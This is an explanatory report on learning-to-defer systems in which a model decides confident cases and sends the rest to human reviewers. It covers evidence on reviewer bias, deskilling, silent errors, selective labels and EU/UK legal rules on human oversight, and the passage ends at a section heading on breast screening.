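*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option to learning to defer. For each possible finding on a chest X-ray, the system chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist without guidance and a radiologist who sees the AI's output. It reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38% of decisions to people. Radiologists who always had guidance were 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.0% for the AI alone and 91.9% for radiologists without guidance. Always showing guidance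 made little difference, so nearly all the gain came from choosing the best option for each decision.

The result is promising, but it comes from stored readings by radiologists who worked with and without AI in an earlier study. The researchers also combined the readings of several radiologists into one, which hides differences between them. None of those radiologists knew that a system would later choose when to guide them. In a hospital, a radiologist who received no guidance on a case might realise that the system had withheld it, like the clinicians who missed more treatments when the tool deferred.

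## What happens when people receive only the difficult cases

A deferral rule changes which cases reviewers work on, whatever they see on the screen. In the invented example, they go from 10,000 mixed cases a week to 2,000 selected ones. The selected cases are harder, the balance between classes may shift, each case takes more effort, and reviewers stop practising on ordinary cases. Evaluation with stored answers accounts for the extra difficulty but misses the other three changes, which can alter the answers reviewers give.

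### Difficult for the model or difficult for people

A confidence threshold sends people the cases that are difficult for the model, and these are often difficult for people too, as they were in the wildlife study. A system that compares the model with the person can instead send people the cases they are likely to handle better than the model would.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023), in which 196 people were asked to identify the object in 20 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as bear and boat. Following Raghu and colleagues' method, the AI system delegated an image when it was more confident in people's answer than in its own. Two groups received delegated images, but only one knew that the images had been delegated. A third group received images drawn at random from the whole test set.

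| | Delegated images, people told | Delegated images, people not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Belief in own ability (out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Satisfaction with the task (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

The AI would have been right on only 60% of the delegated images. When people decided those and the AI decided the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the system delegated about 17% of the images. Telling people about the delegation did not significantly change accuracy, although a similar message raised it in the wildlife study.

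Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation increased people's self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability, and that this made them more accurate. But the groups saw different images. The system had picked the ones it predicted people would get right, so people may have done better and felt more capable because the images were easier for them. They also rated their ability after the task, when they already had an impression of how it had gone. To isolate the effect of delegation, researchers would need to compare people's answers to the same images in a delegated set and in a mixed one.

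There is stronger evidence that the team as a whole improves. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues also found that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI delegated work to people, not when people delegated to the AI.

### When one class dominates the deferred set

Models tend to be less confident about classes that were rare in their training data, so a deferral rule can send people a disproportionate share of those cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti and colleagues measured this for three methods: Geifman and El-Yaniv's confidence threshold, Raghu and colleagues' comparison of model and human error, and the surrogate loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023. In a chest X-ray dataset, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the model decided 90% of all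 cases, the surrogate method deferred 38% of the collapsed-lung cases, the error comparison deferred 46%, and the confidence threshold deferred 48%.

These figures are shares of the rare class, not of the cases sent to reviewers. If collapsed lungs were equally rare in the test images, they would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the X-rays that reviewers received. Reviewers would see a collapsed lung four or five times as often as before, but most of their X-rays would still not show one.

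A class can dominate the deferred set if it is rare in training but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues showed this by removing examples of one class from the training data and retraining the systems, again at 90% coverage. On GalaxyZoo, a set of galaxy images, that class's share of the deferred set rose from about half to 90% with the surrogate method and 91% with the threshold, but only from 46% to 67% with the comparison. On tweets labelled for hate speech, it rose from about half to 90% or more with all three methods. On photographs in ten categories, it rose from around 6% to around 30%.

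#### The galaxy experiment

To test how an uneven mix affects people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Non-smooth galaxies have visible features such as spiral arms. Participants knew that the model had deferred the images to a person, but not how many of each type to expect. One group saw 75 of each type, another saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and the third saw the reverse. All the images came from the same two pools, so the groups differed in the mix of types, not in how hard the images were.

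People did worse on whichever type was in the majority:

| Share of images that were smooth | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Share of answers that were "smooth" | Share expected at the balanced group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 65% | 39% | 27% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 57% | 67% |

The paper gives four of the six accuracies. The other two (65% and 78%) and the last two columns are calculated from its averages. Every difference in accuracy from the balanced group was statistically significant except the rise from 72% to 79%.

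Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the groups where 90% or 10% of the images were smooth. But when both types of image count equally, the balanced group scored 75% and the other two 72% and 74%, so people could tell the types apart about equally well whatever the mix. The groups differed mainly in how readily they called an image smooth. When 90% of the images were smooth, people gave that answer 57% of the time, but they would have given it 67% of the time if they had matched the balanced group's accuracy. When only 10% were smooth, they gave it too often, so in both groups the answers shifted towards an even split.

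In the invented example, if people's accuracy on the deferred cases fell by ten points, the combined system would make more errors than people deciding every case alone.

#### The test-taker explanation

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the test-taker's effect. Students who have chosen the same option several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt themselves and change right answers, because they expect the correct options to be spread out. Someone who expects a fairly even mix of galaxies might likewise become suspicious after calling ten in a row smooth.

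The researchers examined this idea in an exploratory follow-up analysis of the points where participants switched from one answer to the other. In the two uneven groups, the odds that the new answer was right fell by about 5% to 8% for each additional identical answer before the switch. The balanced group showed no such fall. The researchers say this analysis can't settle the question.

Some of that fall could occur even if nobody doubted their earlier answers. When 90% of the images are smooth, a long run of identical answers is usually a run of "smooth", so it ends with a switch to "non-smooth". That answer was wrong about 80% of the time in that group. Short runs are more often runs of "non-smooth", and the switch back to "smooth" was nearly always right. The main result, that people did worse on the majority class, does not depend on this analysis.

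Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn the true mix from their mistakes. Accuracy stayed level across the first, middle and last 50 images, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. But the study took only about ten minutes, so it can't rule out fatigue over a working day. The researchers had also removed poor-quality images and those on which earlier volunteers disagreed most, whereas a real deferred set would contain many such cases.

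### Why radiologists miss rare cancers

Research on visual search predicts the opposite mistake. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

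Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, about 1% of the mammograms screened showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

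The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that may be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should be more careful when they believe real patients are involved.

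The low-prevalence effect comes mostly from people demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The study may overestimate the average increase in reluctance, because smaller studies reported larger increases and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

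Deferral can also make a condition more common among the cases people see, as in the chest X-ray dataset. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of higher prevalence with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had detected 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three other radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancer, read the same mammograms and detected 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

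Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to flag it. The lack of earlier images and patient histories may also explain some of the change. When the readers read the mammograms again with advice from an AI system calibrated for ordinary screening, they detected 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. Advice can therefore move people's standards back towards the model's.

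Overall accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 deferred cases in the invented example are positive. At the clinic error rates in Evans and colleagues' study, reviewers would miss 90 of them and raise 340 false alarms. At the laboratory rates, they would miss 36 and raise 459. The clinic rates produce fewer total errors (430 versus 495) but two and a half times as many missed cases.

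### What could reconcile the two effects

The radiologists in the clinic were biased towards the common answer, while the people sorting galaxies were biased against it. The best explanation so far is that the radiologists knew which answer was common.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals (mostly laboratory technologists) to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Partway through each block of images, the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20% without warning. When participants found out after each answer whether they were right, the drop made both groups more reluctant to report a blast cell, though it affected the professionals less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to report one changed significantly.

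*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the same pattern. People became more cautious about reporting a rare target when they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed, although the reversal was not statistically significant.

People can use feedback to work out how common a target is. If most of their "no" answers turn out to be right, targets must be rare. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "no" may conclude either that targets are rare or that their standard is too strict.

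People who draw the second conclusion may start to see the rare class more often than they should. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple, without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. A similar effect could explain the galaxy results even if people didn't doubt long runs of the same answer. As non-smooth galaxies become rare, people may broaden what they count as non-smooth and so misjudge more smooth ones.

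Radiologists rarely learn immediately whether they were right, but they know from experience that cancer is uncommon in screening, so their results fit this explanation even without feedback. The mammography readers in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study fit it less well, because they adjusted to the mix even though they did not know the proportion of cancer and the paper describes no feedback. Some cancers may have been obvious enough for them to notice how common cancer was. But the professionals in the blood-cell study did not adjust without feedback, so the explanation is incomplete.

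People can also carry over standards from earlier work. In the blood-cell study, participants who had first received feedback while blast cells were rare remained reluctant to identify cells as blast cells in the next block, which had no feedback, even though half the cells were blast cells again. A radiologist who is used to seeing a condition in 3% of patients might similarly apply the old standard to a deferred set in which 15% have it, and miss too many cases.

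A better test would give people the same deferred cases in different mixes, and vary separately whether they know the mix and whether they receive feedback. If knowing the mix is what matters, informed people should lean towards the common class and uninformed people away from it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. This would be easy to do, but it could lead reviewers to start missing cases from the rare class.

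### More effort for each case

The experiments by Bondi, Hemmer, Pesenti and their colleagues did not measure how much more effort a deferred case takes than an ordinary one, but the invented example shows why effort matters. Suppose an easy case takes one minute, a middling case three and a hard case six. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would take 17,000 minutes a week, or 1.7 minutes per case. Reviewing only the deferred cases would take 9,000 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per case.

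The system has therefore removed 80% of the cases but only 47% of the work. If a manager cut reviewers' hours by 80%, they would have an average of 1.7 minutes per case for cases that need an average of 4.5. Their accuracy would probably fall because of the staffing decision, not because of any loss of skill.

Longer reviews also weaken the case for deferral. If £10 is the cost of an average review before deferral, a middling case costs about £18 to review and a hard one about £35. Adding the expected cost of human errors gives these totals:

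| Type of case | Cost if the model decides | Cost if a person decides, at £10 per review | Cost if a person decides, priced by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | £30 | £20 | £28 |
| Hard | £70 | £40 | £65 |

People are still the better choice for both types. But when review costs are based on time, a drop of three percentage points in human accuracy would make the model cheaper for both. Fatigue could easily cause that, although tests of fatigue in deferral systems have so far used simulated reviewers.

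### Losing practice on ordinary cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control, describes how automation can erode the skills it depends on. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to monitor the process and take control when something goes wrong. Doing this well requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which operators gain by running it themselves. The more reliable the automation becomes, the less practice they get, even though the situations that still need them are often the most unusual.

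People who review deferred cases make decisions all day and get plenty of practice on difficult cases, but they lose regular contact with ordinary ones. That contact may help them recognise what is unusual about a difficult case. They would also need experience with ordinary cases if the model failed and they had to take over all the cases again, as in Gan and Gan's economic model. New staff might never gain that experience.

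The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform differently without AI after they have used it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced a polyp-detection tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no randomised comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

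A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of a similar tool. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
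| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The increase among less experienced doctors while they used the tool was statistically significant. After the tool was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the tool was introduced. But for experienced doctors, the trial could not rule out a fall of about five percentage points, which is close to the decline in Poland. Several of the less experienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase.

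Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors in the Polish study were still using AI for some procedures when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary.

Both studies concern AI that assisted doctors by marking possible polyps on the screen, not AI that deferred cases to them. The doctors still examined every patient, so any loss of skill would have come from relying on the markings rather than from no longer seeing ordinary patients. Reviewers in a deferral system may get no help with the cases they receive, so their skills could hold up better on difficult cases and worse on ordinary ones.

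None of these studies provides long-term field evidence on deferral. The experiments by Hemmer, Pesenti and their colleagues lasted about ten minutes, and the colonoscopy studies lasted months but did not involve deferral. A more informative study would follow the same reviewers from before a deferral system starts until at least a year afterwards, and compare them with a group who continue to see every case. It would need to record the time spent on each case, and accuracy separately for each class and level of difficulty. Reviewers would have to keep deciding a few ordinary cases so that researchers could tell whether their skill at these was declining, and the practice might also help preserve that skill.

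## The cases no person sees

In the invented example, the organisation relies on the model to decide 8,000 of the 10,000 weekly cases, so no reviewer sees them. Much of what researchers know about this kind of reliance comes from studies of people who work with alarms.

### What people do when an alarm is silent

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler examined how independent compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (not acting without one) are. In Meyer's earlier analysis, operators' compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and their reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance.

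Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, a fault that occurred in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right.

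The table shows how often students agreed with the alarm:

| Alarm | When it rightly sounded | When it falsely sounded | When it was rightly silent | When it missed a fault | Time to respond to a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% | 0.37 s |

As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed faults still responded quickly when it sounded, but kept checking the gauge when it was silent. They caught 95% of the faults the alarm missed, but this vigilance also led them to report a fault in 18% of the trials where the alarm was correctly silent.

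False alarms hurt performance more than the theory predicts. Students whose alarm was prone to false alerts took about four times as long to respond to a correct one, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target badly before any alert had sounded, which suggests they were watching the gauge even though their alarm never missed a problem. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students whose alarm was prone to misses and no more than 131 in the other two groups. Compliance and reliance are therefore not fully independent. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so they come to distrust the alarm in general.

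Each group had only eight students, and faults were far more common than in most monitoring jobs. But the experiment shows how operators can adjust how much they rely on an alarm. The students whose alarm missed faults knew they couldn't trust its silence, so they checked for themselves.

### Reliance as a design decision

The students could do this because the gauge was in front of them, they were free to look at it, and they soon learned whether they had been right. But reviewers in a deferral system don't see the cases the AI closes, checking those cases is not part of their job, and nobody tells them how many are wrong.

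A silent error is most like a missed fault, and deferring a case that the model would have got right is most like a false alarm. In the invented example, the model would have been right on 1,500 of the 2,000 deferred cases. Reviewers may notice that many deferrals were unnecessary, and become less careful or ask for fewer deferrals. They don't see the 80 silent errors, so their experience gives them little reason to ask for more.

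Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides how much the organisation relies on the model. They usually set it before the system goes live, using old labelled cases, and it stays in place until someone revisits it.

A fixed threshold isn't affected by fatigue or a memorable mistake, whereas the students who had many false alarms kept checking an alarm that never missed a fault. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, a well-chosen threshold may be a better guide to when to rely on the system than an operator's judgment. A fixed threshold is dangerous when the cases change, because it stays the same and nobody is watching the cases the system decides on its own.

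Reviewers' work can provide some indirect evidence about the cases the model decides alone. If the model starts getting more of the deferred cases wrong just below the confidence threshold, it may also be getting worse just above it. Reviewers can't spot this if the system hides the model's answers from them, but the organisation can compare the model's answers with theirs afterwards. A reviewer may also come across a silent error, for example when a moderator opens a deferred reply and sees that the model left up the abusive post above it. Neither kind of evidence helps much with the model's high-confidence mistakes on cases unrelated to the deferred ones.

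### Which errors come back

Silent errors don't always stay hidden. Customers complain, people appeal, borrowers miss payments and auditors reopen old files. But each of these brings back only certain errors, and most of them depend on someone outside the organisation. These are typical examples:

| Silent error | What may reveal it | Who has to notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchase approved | A disputed payment | The cardholder | When they check their statement |
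| Genuine purchase declined | A complaint | The customer | Immediately, if they bother to complain |
| Loan granted to someone who can't repay it | Missed payments | The lender | Months or years later |
| Loan refused to someone who would have repaid it | An appeal | The applicant | Within weeks, or never |
| Harmful post left up | A report from a user | Someone who sees it and objects | While people are still viewing it |
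| Harmless post removed | An appeal | The author | When they discover it has gone |

People complain about decisions that go against them, but few would appeal against a loan they should not have received, so that kind of mistake comes to light only through its consequences. A rejected applicant can appeal, but neither side will ever see whether they would have repaid. As Leitão and colleagues point out, a borrower can fail to repay only if the lender grants the loan, and a company can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approves the purchase.

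Some people don't know that a system has made a decision they could appeal. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guidance page on automated decision-making from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example. A bank's system analyses customers' spending and repayments and decides whether to offer each of them a higher credit limit. No employee looks at a customer's case unless the customer challenges the outcome, which someone who never received an offer might not think to do.

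Counting complaints can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose that 40 of the 80 weekly silent errors are wrong refusals, and that one in five of the people affected appeals successfully. The organisation would then learn of only eight errors. If it treated these as the total, it would estimate its selective risk at 0.1% instead of 1%. If it then made the appeal form harder to find and half as many people appealed, the system would appear to have improved.

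Delay also lets errors accumulate. If the selective risk doubled to 2% and errors typically took 12 weeks to come back, the system would make about 960 extra errors in that time. Meanwhile, the organisation might change the model or the threshold several times, making the cause harder to trace.

An outside regulator may not help much either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the regulator was threatened with legal action over accusations that it had ignored thousands of data protection complaints. The accusations concern complaints in general, but they suggest that a right to complain won't reliably uncover errors.

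In an audit, the organisation chooses which closed cases to reopen, so it can find errors that nobody has complained about, including those that benefited the person concerned.

### How selective labels let errors persist

A dataset has selective labels if the true answer is known only for some cases, because an earlier decision determined which ones anyone checked. Lykouris and Weng call the version in content moderation selective sampling. A deferral system can create the problem as follows:

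1. The model decides the 8,000 cases it is confident about, and nobody records a true answer for them.
2. Reviewers decide the other 2,000, and the organisation stores their answers as the truth.
3. Managers monitor the model by comparing its answers with the stored ones.
4. Developers retrain the model on the stored answers.
5. The new model makes the same confident mistakes as the old one and closes those cases too, so reviewers never get a chance to correct them.

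Monitoring only the deferred cases can make the model look worse or better than it is. If reviewers were always right, the managers in this example would measure the model's accuracy as 75%, because they checked only the cases it deferred. Its accuracy on all 10,000 cases is 94.2%. If a new type of fraud appeared and the model confidently approved it, accuracy on the closed cases might fall from 99% to 96%. Silent errors would then rise from 80 to 320 a week, while the managers' figure stayed at 75%. Leitão and colleagues warn that fraudsters may change their methods in response to a detection system, so a weakness of this kind could attract more fraud.

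Retraining on the deferred cases doesn't solve this, because they contain few or no examples of the new fraud. Adding the closed cases to the training data, with the model's own answers treated as correct, would include 80 wrong answers a week, or more than 4,000 a year, and teach the next model to repeat them.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that learning to defer can't easily help with these cases because, without true answers, nobody can measure how accurate the model or people are on them. A model trained only on the labelled cases has to extrapolate to the others and may do so wrongly.

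#### When the decision itself prevents an answer

In a closed case, the true answer may be missing only because nobody looked. In other cases, the decision prevents the outcome from occurring or becoming known, which can happen even when people make every decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child maltreatment hotlines, where researchers can observe the outcome only if a worker decides a call needs further attention.

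Both papers propose learning from cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If nearly every worker would dismiss a certain kind of call, developers can use that agreement in place of the missing outcome. In simulations with selective labels, this approach did best except in its known failure case. One risk is that experts sometimes agree because they share a bias. The method also needs human decisions. Cases the system closes itself have none, so a deferral system would have to use decisions from before its launch.

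Partial outcomes can still help compare two systems. Leitão and colleagues mention a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compares how many cases each system flags with how many bad outcomes it misses. For example, if two fraud models each decline 2% of similar purchases, and fraud later turns up in 0.3% of all purchases with one model and 0.2% with the other, the second is better. The company can tell this without knowing how many of the declined purchases were genuine, but only if it eventually discovers the fraud.

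#### A measured example

The best quantitative evidence comes from Saketos and colleagues' experiments on language models. They compared their cautious algorithm, KL-PBD, with a simple version that averages past results. The simple version can stop deferring after a few lucky answers and then never correct its estimate.

These are the results for one Qwen model on medical questions. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best policy:

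| Number of rounds | Regret with a simple average | Regret with KL-PBD |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 234 | 52 |
| 50,000 | 1,181 | 84 |
| 100,000 | 2,360 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 4,718 | 115 |

The simple version lost as much per round at the end as at the beginning, so more experience did not help. Its results also depended heavily on luck. Over 100 runs with a smaller model on mathematics questions, it deferred between 15% and 31% of questions, and its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred less tended to do worse.

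Better models can make the problem harder to detect. On a set of school mathematics questions, KL-PBD had collected 9,901 expert answers by the halfway point with a weak model, but only 2,649 with a stronger one, because it deferred less often. KL-PBD assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once it has enough evidence to stop deferring at a level, it could miss a later decline in accuracy there for the same reason as the simple version. The experiments also leave out expert mistakes.

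### The law on decisions without human review

Data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone credit would normally count, while discarding a blank wildlife photograph would not. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system itself.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

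Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK inherited nearly identical wording, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22 Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces.

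Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under this article.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders, had argued that the lender makes the decision. If the court had agreed, people would have had little protection, since the lender often couldn't explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

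The ruling matters for deferred cases as well as closed ones. A closed case that significantly affects someone is a solely automated decision on any reading. If reviewers see the model's score on deferred cases and almost always follow it, the ruling's reasoning suggests that those decisions may also count as solely automated. This is an inference, because the ruling concerned two separate companies, not a model and a reviewer within one company.

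#### The UK's changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that depends on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

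The UK GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make significant decisions this way, but they must inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

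These safeguards rely on the affected person to object, so they work much better for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), are even more one-sided, because they treat a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse.

Organisations can also be wrong about which rules apply to them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. The regulator's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement.

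Deferring a case might itself be a significant decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses predicted risk to decide how urgently to treat patients, which counts as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. A deferral system that leaves patients or benefit claimants waiting in a long review queue could raise a similar question, even if a person makes the final decision.

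#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor how it works, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The degree of oversight depends on the risks, the context and how independently the system operates.

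As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

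A system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An organisation could therefore launch a deferral system in 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether raising the system's coverage would count as a significant change. Raising it could mean changing one number in a settings file, but might double the number of decisions no person sees.

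### Whether reviewing some cases counts as overseeing the rest

For human involvement to be meaningful under the UK regulator's draft guidance, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should assess each decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. By the same reasoning, the 8,000 closed cases in the invented example have no human involvement, however carefully reviewers examine the other 2,000.

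The guidance also states that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before the system makes decisions about people. The person who chose the threshold decided how much the organisation relies on the model, but that wouldn't make them a participant in each decision the model makes alone.

In its guidance, the ICO treats a model as making a decision when it evaluates personal information and reaches a judgement about someone. An organisation might argue that the model only applies a threshold set by a person. The ICO accepts this argument for very simple rules, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it takes, but the argument is much weaker for a model that makes judgements about people.

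The guidance is still a draft, which the regulator published on 31 March 2026. A new body took over the regulator's work on 30 September, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the Information Commission's Office, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version could be more lenient about spot checks, although the legal definition also refers to involvement in "the decision", which is hard to apply to a decision that nobody looked at.

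The AI Act leaves more room for partial review. Article 14 concerns oversight of the system as a whole and does not generally require a person to examine every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A deferral system could meet the requirement while deciding most cases by itself, as long as the people overseeing it can detect problems.

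Reviewing only the deferred cases would achieve this poorly, because a new error among the closed cases might not appear in the deferred ones. The overseers would also need evidence from the closed cases, such as a random sample. Such a sample could support a claim to oversee the system under the AI Act, but under the UK's draft guidance, the cases outside the sample would still be solely automated decisions.

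## Breast screening as a measured example

Breast screening has unusually good data on what goes wrong when fewer people look at each case. Cancer registries record many of the cancers that screening misses, so researchers can count mistakes that would go unnoticed in most other fields.

In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram independently, which is called double reading. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Norway. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most recalls are false alarms. In 2024, the Norwegian programme recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63%, according to *How much radiologist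 time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026).

Screen-detected cancers are those that doctors find through a recall. Interval cancers are those they diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due, usually within two years. The number of interval cancers only roughly measures silent errors, because some of these cancers grow after the mammogram. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier images.

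Three large studies differ in who still looks at the images that an AI system considers least suspicious:

| Study | Who reads the least suspicious images | Who reads the rest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | One radiologist | Two radiologists | 0% |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Two radiologists, at least one of whom can see that the AI has tagged the image "normal" | Two radiologists | 0% |
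| AITIC (Spain) | Nobody | Two radiologists | 63.6% |

MASAI and AITIC used the same version of a commercial system, Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. About a tenth of examinations should receive each score. The manufacturer classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.

### One reader instead of two

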